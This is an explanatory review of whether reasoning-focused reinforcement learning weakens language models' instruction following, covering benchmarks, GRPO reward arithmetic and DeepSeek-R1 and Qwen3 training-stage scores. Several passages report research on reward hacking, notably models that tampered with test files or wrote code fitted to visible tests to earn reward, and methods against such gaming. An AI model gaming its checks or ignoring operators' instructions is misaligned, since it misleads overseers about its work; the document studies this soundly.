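# Does reasoning training permanently weaken instruction following in language models?

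## What is lost, and the two explanations of it

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers make them chiefly through reasoning RL, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI's o1 series (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) brought the method to wide attention. These models solve much harder problems than earlier chat models could, but many of them follow instructions less well. One explanation is that the training process is unfinished, and later training removes the problem. The other is that rewarding results itself causes the problem, so it will keep coming back.

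Suppose a user poses a problem from a mathematics competition and asks for the answer only in Chinese and in under 500 words. The model works at length and reaches the right number, but its response is two pages of English. A grader who checked only the number would give it full credit. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MathIF, which adds conditions like these to mathematics problems ranging from primary-school to olympiad level. The paper sorts responses by whether the answer was right and whether the response met every condition. In the four models examined this way, responses that did both were less common than either those that only got the answer right or those that only met the conditions.

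In such a case, the model loses some of its steerability, which is how reliably it changes its behaviour as instructed. This matters most to the operator, the person or company that deploys the model and sets its standing instructions, usually in a system prompt. For example, an operator who runs a tutoring service may want the model to give pupils hints but not finished solutions. A model that solves every problem outright is no use to that operator, even if its solutions are good.

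### How a developer builds a reasoning model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes four stages of post-training for the team's largest models. These include both the stage that critics blame for weakening instruction following and the stages that supposedly repair the damage.

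The training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example responses. The Qwen team's examples were long chains of thought on mathematics, code, logic and science. The team excluded problems whose answers are hard to verify and requests for general text, and deliberately kept this stage short to leave room for the next one.

In the next stage, reasoning RL, the model makes many attempts at each of 3,995 problems, a checker marks them, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The model receives an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result passes the check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained an experimental model called R1-Zero in a similar way, but also rewarded it for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. The English answer in the example above would get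 the same reward as a Chinese one under such a scheme.

Thinking mode fusion is a further round of fine-tuning. The Qwen team wanted a model that could also answer without a long chain of thought when a user asked for that. They trained it on a mix of solutions the reasoning model had produced and short, direct responses to a much wider range of requests, including instruction following, translation, creative writing and role-play. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt selects the mode.

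The next stage is general RL, which rewards the model on more than 20 kinds of task. One of these is following the user's instructions on content, format, length and structure. A program can give the reward for constraints it can check, and another model scores the rest. Rewarding a model for meeting stated constraints is called instruction-following RL, and some researchers use it on its own.

Other developers train their models differently. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, went through fine-tuning, reasoning RL, a broader round of fine-tuning and a last round of RL. That last round used general instruction data and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Many small reasoning models skip RL and learn by imitating a larger model, a method called distillation.

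A checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training, can therefore come from before or after the stages that train instruction following. Comparing a checkpoint taken right after reasoning RL with a finished chat model means comparing a partly trained model with a fully trained one.

### How IFEval and IFBench score a response

Whether a response follows an instruction is often a matter of taste, for example when the instruction is to be funny. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only instructions that a short program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase.

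The program returns a yes or no for every instruction. Researchers can count the share of all instructions that the model met, or the share of prompts on which it met every instruction. Fu and colleagues call the prompt-level figure hard accuracy. It is stricter, since a response that meets two instructions out of three scores zero. In late 2023, GPT-4 met 84% of IFEval's instructions, and it met every instruction in 77% of the prompts.

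A checking program can fail a response that followed the instruction. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, a plain comparison of the two strings may record a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a loose score alongside the strict one. For the loose score, the program checks the original response and every version made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The instruction counts as followed if any of these eight versions passes. The loose score can also pass a response that broke the instruction, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed, so they treat it as a supplement. The Qwen and DeepSeek reports both give the strict, prompt-level score.

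By 2025, even some small models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) attributes this largely to overfitting. Developers train on synthetic instructions, and at least one published recipe took them from IFEval's own list. The paper's replacement benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 previously unreleased prompts from real chat logs. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scoring.

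When IFBench appeared, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the benchmarks as a failure to generalize. That is probably mostly right, but they also chose constraints for their difficulty, which must explain some of the gap. IFBench's protection against training on the test also weakens over time, because its constraints and checking code are now public.

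Neither benchmark's program checks how well a response does the task itself, so one that meets every condition but answers the question badly gets full marks. The usual scoring also ignores the chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark from Together AI and Stanford University, tests instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. The best open model tested followed these instructions in fewer than a quarter of cases.

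### The transient view and the structural view

The transient view holds that lost steerability comes from an unfinished training pipeline and that later stages repair it. The weak form of this view claims that, after the last stages, the model does about as well on instruction-following benchmarks as a comparable chat model. The strong form adds that the repair does not reduce problem-solving ability, and that it extends to kinds of instruction that were not graded in any repair stage. A developer can make the weak form true by training on IFEval-like constraints until the IFEval score recovers, and still not know whether the model will respect an operator's rule about which files to leave alone.

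DeepSeek's forecast is close to the weak form. *DeepSeek-R1* lists structured output and tool use among the model's shortcomings, but adds that "we believe the issue will be addressed in the next version" because a training environment for such skills is not hard to build. This prediction covers only two skills, both easy to grade, so it should not be read as a general claim about instruction following. The Qwen team's account supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. Instruction-following scores rose through the last two training stages while scores on some hard mathematics and coding problems slipped, and the team say they accepted that decline to make the model more versatile.

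*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) offers more recent support for the view that the loss is easy to repair. The method finds the first place where a chain of thought breaks an instruction, supplies corrected text, and trains the model on it. The model got better at following instructions about reasoning and largely kept its skills on the other tasks the researchers measured. This result comes closer to the strong form than anything in the developers' reports. However, the model may have lost some skill on those other tasks, and the improvement was in the same kind of instruction that the corrections addressed.

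The structural view is that training on outcomes inherently favours solving the task over following instructions. In its weak form, compliance drifts because an outcome reward doesn't measure it, so nothing preserves it while training changes the model's weights for other reasons. This can happen even if following instructions doesn't conflict with solving the task. In the strong form, following instructions lowers accuracy. A model that has to reason in an unfamiliar language, or stop at 500 words, will get fewer problems right. If the training prompts include such conditions but meeting them earns no reward, attempts that disregard the conditions earn more reward, and training makes them more common.

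There is some evidence that meeting a condition can lower a model's performance. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, equal to the proportion of its words in the target language, and found that the model performed slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. Even a slight loss gives the strong argument some basis. How far the argument holds depends on how large such losses are in general, and on whether a model that learns to disregard one condition also learns to disregard others.

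Fu and colleagues argue for a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions under the training methods in use when they wrote. Their introduction calls it "an inherent trade-off," which sounds like the strong structural form, but their conclusion asks developers to rethink current training methods so that models can reason well without drifting from what the user wants. That request would make no sense if the trade-off held under every possible method. Someone who holds the transient view could accept most of their claim.

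The weak forms of the two views are compatible. Compliance may drift while the reward doesn't measure it and return once a later stage rewards it, and scores charted by stage would then fit both views. The strong forms conflict, but there is a lot of room between them, since repair could have moderate drawbacks or work only for some instructions. One result already counts against the word "inherently". When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for meeting constraints, the models began to prioritize the constraint over the task. Whether a model favors the constraint or the task seems to depend heavily on which one the reward covers.

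### Three conditions that go by the name of loss

Saying that a model has "lost" the ability to follow instructions can mean that it never learned to, that it learned and then forgot, or that it still can but usually doesn't. People on both sides switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

R1-Zero is the clearest case of a model that was never taught to follow instructions. DeepSeek trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it believed human examples would limit what the model could discover. A low instruction-following score for such a model is not evidence that training damaged the ability. Often there is also no earlier score to compare it with. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, did not score their base models before training because those models lacked a chat template, the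 fixed layout that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

Forgetting means that a later version of a model follows instructions less well than an earlier one. Fu and colleagues compared three such pairs. In one of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81% on IFEval, and s1-32B, which other researchers had made from it, scored 58%. s1-32B learned to reason by imitating written examples, without reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning training can weaken instruction following, but it doesn't show whether outcome rewards do too.

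A model can also have an ability and not use it. Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, just before the answer. The models then complied more often, though they solved fewer problems. Their weights had not changed, so the rise in compliance would be very unlikely if they had lost the skill.

*RAIN-Merging* (2026) is harder to interpret. It aims to improve a reasoning model's instruction following without retraining, by combining its weights with those of other trained models. A gain from merging would not prove that the ability was dormant in the reasoning model, since it may have come from another model in the merge. But it would suggest that one set of weights can support both reasoning and instruction following, which the strong form of the structural explanation has to allow for.

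An operator can recover some of an unused ability by changing the prompt, for instance by placing a rule closer to where the answer begins. If the model forgot the ability or never acquired it, the operator depends on the developer. Untaught skills fit the transient view well, and forgetting fits the weak form of either view. The strong structural form predicts a model that complies only when reminded, but Fu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a long chain of thought puts the instruction far from the answer.

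### Observations that would favour each view

The weak forms of the two explanations make the same prediction about IFEval scores, so a recovered score does little to decide between them. A better test is whether the model follows kinds of instructions that no repair stage graded. If a model trained on word limits and keywords also follows IFBench's odd ratio requirements and rules that no program can check, such as the tutoring service's ban on finished solutions, that would favour the strong transient form. If compliance returns only for the kinds of instructions that were rewarded, the weak structural form is right about the mechanism, and each new kind of instruction will need its own training.

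The Qwen team suspect that their losses in mathematics and coding came from training on a broad range of general tasks, so the losses can't be attributed to instruction following in particular. A controlled experiment could isolate its effect on problem solving by starting two training runs from the same checkpoint, with equal amounts of reasoning RL, and rewarding instruction following in only one. Equal problem-solving scores would favour the transient view, while a gap that persisted however long the runs continued would favour the structural one.

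Developers could also resume reasoning RL on a repaired model. A fresh decline would count against the view that repair is permanent, but it would fit drift and selection equally well. To separate those two, developers would have to see which instructions the model stops following first. Drift gives no particular reason for a word limit to suffer more than a set closing phrase. Under selection, the word limit and the unfamiliar language should fail early because they get in the way of the answer, while the closing phrase should survive because the model can easily add it once the problem is solved.

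On the transient view, the difference in steerability between reasoning models and chat models should shrink over several generations as developers complete their pipelines, and then stay small. The strong form of the structural view implies that the difference will grow again wherever developers push reasoning RL further or apply it to longer tasks, starting with the instructions that no reward covers.

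## What a reward for correct answers does to instruction following

The structural view is a claim about what a training method does, and simple arithmetic can test much of it. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Many other groups have since used it or a variant.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

GRPO works on one question at a time. The model writes a group of answers, 16 of them in R1's training, and a checker scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around the mean. This gives the answer's advantage:

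A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of the adjustments keeps training stable.

Training assigns every token in an answer the same advantage, the value that determines how much the token's probability rises or falls. If an answer is correct but in the wrong language, training makes that choice of language more probable along with the mathematics. A reward for compliance also applies to the whole answer, so, as *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* points out, one local slip in a long chain of thought lowers the probability of the entire chain.

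Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but if 15 are correct, each of them has an advantage of 0.26. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers and is zero when they match. *DeepSeekMath* keeps this penalty separate from the reward, so the advantages depend on the scores alone. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, about 25 times over the run. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counted the distance the model had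 moved before it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, note that DAPO and GSPO, two more recent methods, have no KL penalty.

### A length limit that lowers accuracy

Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem with a 500-word limit on the answer, and it writes 16 answers. Eight stay within the limit, and four of those are correct. The other eight exceed it, and six of those are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect answer gets 0, regardless of length.

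The mean reward is 10/16, or 0.625. The standard deviation is 0.484 when dividing by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its written formula. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each incorrect one −1.29. The advantage averages −0.26 over the eight compliant answers and +0.26 over the eight long ones. Training on this group makes the model more likely to exceed the limit, although the reward does not depend on length.

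With a different reward, the same 16 answers can push the model the other way:

| What earns reward | Mean reward within the limit | Mean reward over the limit | Average advantage within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.26 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.25 for staying within the limit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.50 for staying within the limit | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
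| 1 for an answer that is correct and within the limit | 0.50 | 0 | +0.58 |

The bonus has to exceed 0.25 because that is the difference in accuracy between the long answers and the compliant ones. A developer will rarely know this difference in advance, and it varies from problem to problem. If the bonus is above 1, a wrong answer of the right length earns more than a correct one that is too long, which may be why the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained prioritized the constraint over the task. Rewarding only answers that are both correct and compliant avoids having to choose a bonus, but it cuts the number of rewarded answers in this group from ten to four, and on a harder problem it might leave none.

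If the two sets of answers had been equally accurate, with five correct out of eight in each, both averages would be zero. Chance would still push length up or down in individual groups, but not consistently in either direction.

A single group shows which way training pushes compliance, but not where compliance ends up. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, training of this kind with a pass/fail reward leads to a model that is always correct and otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the starting model. If the model is flexible enough, it ends up giving only the starting model's correct answers, in their original proportions. In the example, four of the ten correct answers are within the limit, so compliance would fall from 50% to 40% and stop there.

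A KL penalty would barely change this. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula in which the ideal model under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's coefficient. With β at 0.001, a correct answer gains a factor of e^1000 over an incorrect one, and compliance still ends at 40%. The decline stops there because correct answers within the limit get the same reward as correct answers over it.

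The theorem assumes that the model can learn to be right every time, but it may not be able to on hard problems. If its accuracy stayed at 50% within the 500-word limit and 75% over it however long training went on, every new batch of problems would push it further towards exceeding the limit, and compliance would keep falling towards zero. How much compliance the model loses therefore depends on whether it learns to solve the problems in under 500 words. Whether it does is probably the most important open question about the strong structural form, and we can't answer it from the algorithm alone.

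### What selection against instructions requires

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the general principle behind this example the "behavioral selection model": training favours whatever tendencies in a model lead to the behaviour that training selects. Training selects against following an instruction only if the instruction is in the training prompts and following it makes a correct answer less likely.

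Ordinary mathematics prompts contain almost no instructions. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero deliberately asked only for the tags that the reward covered. DeepSeek also required final answers in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the checker could find them. Outcome rewards do preserve the model's adherence to the few instructions that the checker depends on, because an answer that ignored the format would lose its reward even if the mathematics was right.

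A reward for correct answers also doesn't select against following instructions that don't affect accuracy, such as a request to end with a fixed phrase. How much word limits and unfamiliar languages reduce accuracy is an empirical question.

The model also has to break the instruction some of the time for the reward to select against compliance. If a share s of its answers comply, the pressure against compliance is proportional to s × (1 − s), multiplied by the difference in accuracy and divided by the standard deviation. The s × (1 − s) term is largest when the model complies half the time. At 99% compliance the pressure is about 25 times weaker, because there are so few non-compliant answers to reinforce. Training instruction following thoroughly before reasoning RL will therefore slow selection against compliance.

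The rarity of violations may not slow their spread for long, since the pressure grows as they become more common. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar process with GRPO. Its models could pass a test either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it, and the main reward was for passing. Of eight models trained this way directly, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then took models that had not learned to tamper and fine-tuned them on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved tampering. Several of these models began tampering during reinforcement learning, and one ended up doing so in 96% of its answers. The standard prompts didn't explicitly forbid tampering, so the study doesn't directly test instruction breaking, but it suggests by analogy that a rare violation can spread quickly when it earns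 reward.

If a model follows instructions less well after training on plain mathematics problems, the loss must come from drift, in which behaviour changes without the reward favouring the change, or from generalization, in which the model applies something it learned in training to prompts that contain instructions. Training can't have directly selected against following those instructions, because the training prompts didn't include them.

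### Drift, and why reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation

Instruction following can drift because a model uses the same weights for every task. An adjustment that helps with algebra can also change how the model responds to a request for a formal email.

A control experiment in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) shows that training can change a model's behaviour even when the reward carries no information. The researchers repeated a reinforcement-learning run with random rewards, and the average answer shrank from about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,200. A random reward doesn't favour short answers, so some other part of the training procedure must have caused the change.

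In theory, reinforcement learning should cause less drift than SFT. SFT trains a model on examples from elsewhere, which may be very unlike anything it would write, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers and shifts probability among things it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained small models both ways, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning preserved older skills better at the same level of performance on the new task. They used IFEval as one of their tests of older skills.

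They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. Much of their evidence comes from a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many solutions were possible, some much closer than others to the network's existing behaviour. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers worked out the closest possible solution and trained the network to imitate it, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting seems to depend on how close the training examples are to the model's existing behaviour, so SFT can do well with the right examples.

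The evidence from language models is weaker, with KL divergence explaining 71% of the variation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends the measure as a practical way to estimate forgetting, but the 96% figure it quotes is for the digit network. Chen and colleagues agree that learning from the model's own answers is what protects older skills, and they found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. But they also found that the proposed link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left more of a small model's internal circuits intact than SFT did, and suggests this as part of the explanation.

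Chen and colleagues also give a simple model in which reinforcement learning can lose this advantage. They represent a language model's behaviour as a bell curve that starts over an old skill and has to move to cover a new one. With a single curve, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than imitation, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old skill compared with 0.64. With two curves, one for each skill, reinforcement learning moves the new curve and leaves the old one mostly unchanged, while imitation draws probability away from the old skill. Real language models have many skills, so the second case is probably more realistic. But a mathematics problem with a word limit requires both problem solving and instruction following. If the language model doesn't separate these skills, reinforcement learning may protect instruction following least on the prompts that MathIF tests.

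Luo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong thing to measure. A model might behave almost as before on mathematics prompts and quite differently on prompts with instructions. When they trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it. They prove that the loss on an old task can be no larger than

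B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The old task here would be answering prompts with instructions. For a pass/fail test of compliance and answers of up to 500 tokens, D must be no more than 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of at most five percentage points. For answers of up to 10,000 tokens, it must be 20 times smaller. The actual loss may be far below this limit, but the formula offers very little reassurance about models that write long chains of thought.

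On balance, the theory makes large losses from drift less likely under reinforcement learning than under SFT, but it doesn't rule them out. It also suggests that the fine-tuning that often comes before reasoning RL may be a source of losses. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) followed models through both stages on puzzles such as an arithmetic card game. Performance under altered rules peaked early in SFT and then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost ability if SFT had been neither too short nor too long, but performance never exceeded the earlier peak. They measured reasoning, not instruction following, which may not recover in the same way.

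### How a habit from training reaches other prompts

Training on prompts without instructions can still reduce compliance, because the habits a model learns there can carry over to prompts with instructions. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the average answer grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens when the model was rewarded for correct answers, but shrank to 900 when it was rewarded only for using the required format. Rewarding correct answers had taught the model to write at length, presumably because longer work solved more problems. That habit can make the model less likely to comply when an operator asks for a short answer.

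Seeing which instructions fail first may not reveal selection. A model could start breaking word limits because training selected against following them, or because it learned to write long answers to problems that had no limit. A better experiment would compare two runs of reasoning RL on the same problems, one with word limits in the prompts and one without, with no reward for compliance in either. If both models became worse at following word limits, that would point to habit or drift. A much larger decline in the run with limits would be evidence of selection.

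A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to disregard instructions in general. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that identical behaviour in training can have very different consequences in deployment, depending on what produced it. Suppose a model keeps exceeding a word limit on hard problems. It may have learned that hard problems need long solutions, in which case it should still keep to a limit when writing a product description. Or it may have learned, with the same training scores, that only the answer matters, in which case the product description will probably be too long as well.

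*Countdown-Code* provides some evidence that rule-breaking spreads to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on ordinary programming problems, where cheating meant writing code to fit the particular tests the models could see, a different trick from the one learned in training. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from about 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

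What a model learns from an answer also seems to depend on what the prompt asked for. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on code that passed a test without solving the problem. Models whose training prompts asked for such code were less likely to produce it later when given normal prompts. Unrelated instructions in the training prompts worked much less well. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* develops a similar idea by having the model answer prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training it on those answers as if the prompts had allowed misbehaviour.

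Training on plain mathematics problems should teach a model to write at length without teaching it that length limits are unimportant, because a long answer to a problem with no word limit doesn't break any instruction. The model is more likely to learn to disregard instructions when the training prompts contain them and it earns reward while ignoring them. A developer might reduce this risk by removing from the prompts any instruction that the reward doesn't cover, but the model would then get no practice in following that instruction while it reasons.

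Reasoning training can also harm one behavior while barely changing another. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports a model whose IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 after reasoning RL with GRPO, while it became much more likely to hallucinate when using tools. A nearly unchanged benchmark score therefore doesn't rule out side effects on the model's reliability.

### Which structural claim survives

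At least with GRPO, a reward for results doesn't have to favour solving the task over following instructions. The algorithm uses only scores, so a developer can count an answer as a success only if it is correct and meets the stated conditions. In the example, this reversed the pressure on length. The difference in accuracy remained, but it no longer gave long answers an advantage.

A reward for correct answers can weaken instruction following when it gives no credit for compliance. If the training prompts include an instruction that lowers accuracy when followed, training will favour answers that ignore it. If the instruction never appears in training, the reward doesn't directly protect compliance, and whether compliance suffers depends on how the model drifts and what it generalizes from training. The size of these losses can't be determined from theory alone.

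Every real reward leaves something out, because some rules are hard for a program to check and no developer can list in advance every rule that operators will write. This makes the surviving claim more important in practice than it may sound. But using it to defend the stronger claim assumes that training on some rules does little for the others. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalizing tampering in their puzzle also reduced cheating on the programming problems, from 38% to 15% in one model, which was still far above the 3% at which that model began. Rewarding or penalizing some behaviour can therefore affect behaviour that no one graded.

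None of these mechanisms makes a loss of instruction following permanent by itself. If the reward is changed to favor compliance, training pushes the model back toward it, provided that the model still complies some of the time. If it never complies, GRPO has no compliant answers to reinforce, and changing the reward won't help until another method gets the model to produce some. Supervised fine-tuning on compliant examples can do that, and the Qwen team's pipeline has such a stage just before general RL.

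## Developers' scores stage by stage

The size of the losses can't be determined from theory, so it has to be measured in real models. Most developers publish benchmark results only for the finished model, but DeepSeek, the Qwen team and Amazon have also published scores for checkpoints between training stages. These scores show when instruction following rose or fell.

Small changes in these scores mean little. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and two equally good checkpoints can easily differ by two or three points. The usual mathematics benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Developers run each problem many times to reduce the noise, but 30 problems are still a small sample.

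### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek saved three checkpoints while developing R1, named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. *DeepSeek-R1* lists their scores next to those of R1-Zero, the experimental model that skipped supervised fine-tuning. In the table below, ArenaHard is a set of open-ended requests with answers judged by another model, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Checkpoint | Most recent training | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
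|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand conversational examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general data | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero's IFEval score of 46.6 doesn't show whether its training raised or lowered its instruction following, because DeepSeek gives no IFEval score for the base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 separately from that same base model, so Dev1 was not built from R1-Zero. Training on a few thousand examples was enough for Dev1 to score 25 points higher than R1-Zero.

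The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is a better test of the structural view. DeepSeek ran reasoning RL between these two checkpoints, and the AIME score rose from 59 to 74 while IFEval barely changed. Instruction following may have dropped by two or three points, which is within the margin of error, but a drop as large as that of s1-32B, which scored 23 points below the chat model it came from, would have been obvious.

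Besides scoring outcomes, this stage included DeepSeek's reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. That reward doesn't cover word counts or forbidden keywords, yet the IFEval score held up.

Results on broader requests were mixed. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0 both have a model compare answers to general requests. The ArenaHard score fell by 3.8 points, while the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 50.1 to 55.8. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning RL has limited influence on benchmarks of this kind. That seems fair, although the results could also mean that performance worsened on some kinds of request and improved on others.

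Most of the improvement in IFEval after Dev1 came from the last two stages. For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek sampled many solutions, kept the good ones and mixed them with examples unrelated to reasoning, such as writing tasks. IFEval rose by 6.1 points in that round and by another 5.2 in the final round of RL.

For that final round, DeepSeek lists rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests, but no checker for stated constraints. The IFEval score therefore improved without direct training on its kind of constraint. This supports the strong transient view, but only modestly, because the helpfulness model presumably gave higher scores to answers that did what the user asked, and so probably rewarded compliance indirectly.

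ArenaHard's rise from 75.6 to 92.3 in the same stage deserves less weight. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on preferences it collected using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the language model was rewarded for answers that a judge much like the benchmark's would prefer.

R1's problem solving improved while its instruction following recovered. Over the last two stages, its AIME score rose from 74.0 to 79.8 and its LiveCodeBench score from 63.5 to 65.9, probably in part because both stages included reasoning data. R1 also ended close to DeepSeek-V3, a comparable chat model that the company made from the same base, in instruction following. V3 has an IFEval score of 86.1 in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, against 83.3 for R1.

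### Qwen3-32B

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B after reasoning RL, after thinking mode fusion and after general RL. The first three columns of scores below are for answers with a chain of thought, and the last is for the finished model answering without one. Multi-IF tests instruction following in eight languages. LengthCtrl, the team's own test, scores how close the model comes to a target length in creative writing tasks.

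| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL | After general RL, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

Mode fusion is supervised fine-tuning, which can damage skills a model already has. To reduce this risk, the team gave the reasoning model the problems from the first training stage again and kept its good solutions as the examples with thinking, so this part of the training used the model's own output. The examples without thinking included mathematics, coding and general requests, and the team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists.

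Examples without thinking still contained an empty thinking block. This keeps the format the same in both modes and lets a developer force a direct answer by inserting the empty block. For longer conversations, the team scattered flags for both modes through the user's messages and trained the model to obey the latest one. On a test of this skill, the model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general RL, which directly rewarded obeying the flags.

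Fusion also enabled the model to answer sensibly from an unfinished chain of thought, though the team had not trained it to do so. When the chain reaches the user's limit, the software cuts it off, inserts a note that time is short, and lets the model answer.

In general RL, the team used two kinds of model as judges alongside the checking programs. For tasks with a known good answer, an older Qwen model compared the response with that answer, so correct responses didn't fail because of their layout. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response. The tasks also included using tools over several turns, with feedback from a real environment, and answering questions from retrieved documents without inventing facts.

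IFEval rose by 12 points across the two stages, and 5.4 of those points came from fusion, before training included any reward for following instructions. The team lists instruction following only among the examples without thinking, yet the model also improved with thinking on. Either the skill carried over from one mode to the other, or the examples revived an ability that reasoning training had left unused. In both cases, a model can regain some ability to follow instructions when thinking without practising it in that mode.

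Problem-solving scores fell slightly in both stages, by a total of 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The AIME loss is less than one problem, but the team sampled each problem 64 times, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain all of it. The team accepted this decline for the sake of versatility.

The model lost 2.4 points on AIME, 1.9 of them during fusion. Instruction-following RL can't have caused that part of the loss, because during fusion the model was imitating examples and wasn't rewarded for compliance. On LiveCodeBench, slightly more than half of the loss came during general RL, but that stage rewarded more than 20 kinds of task at once, so the scores don't show whether training on instruction following was responsible.

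Length control recovered least. The finished model scored 73.5 on LengthCtrl with thinking and 87.3 without, although both modes use the same weights. General RL narrowed the gap only from 14.3 points to 13.8. But on IFEval, the model scored slightly higher with thinking. This pattern fits a tendency to write at length better than a general failure to follow instructions, but the two modes were also trained on different examples, so the thinking itself may not be the cause.

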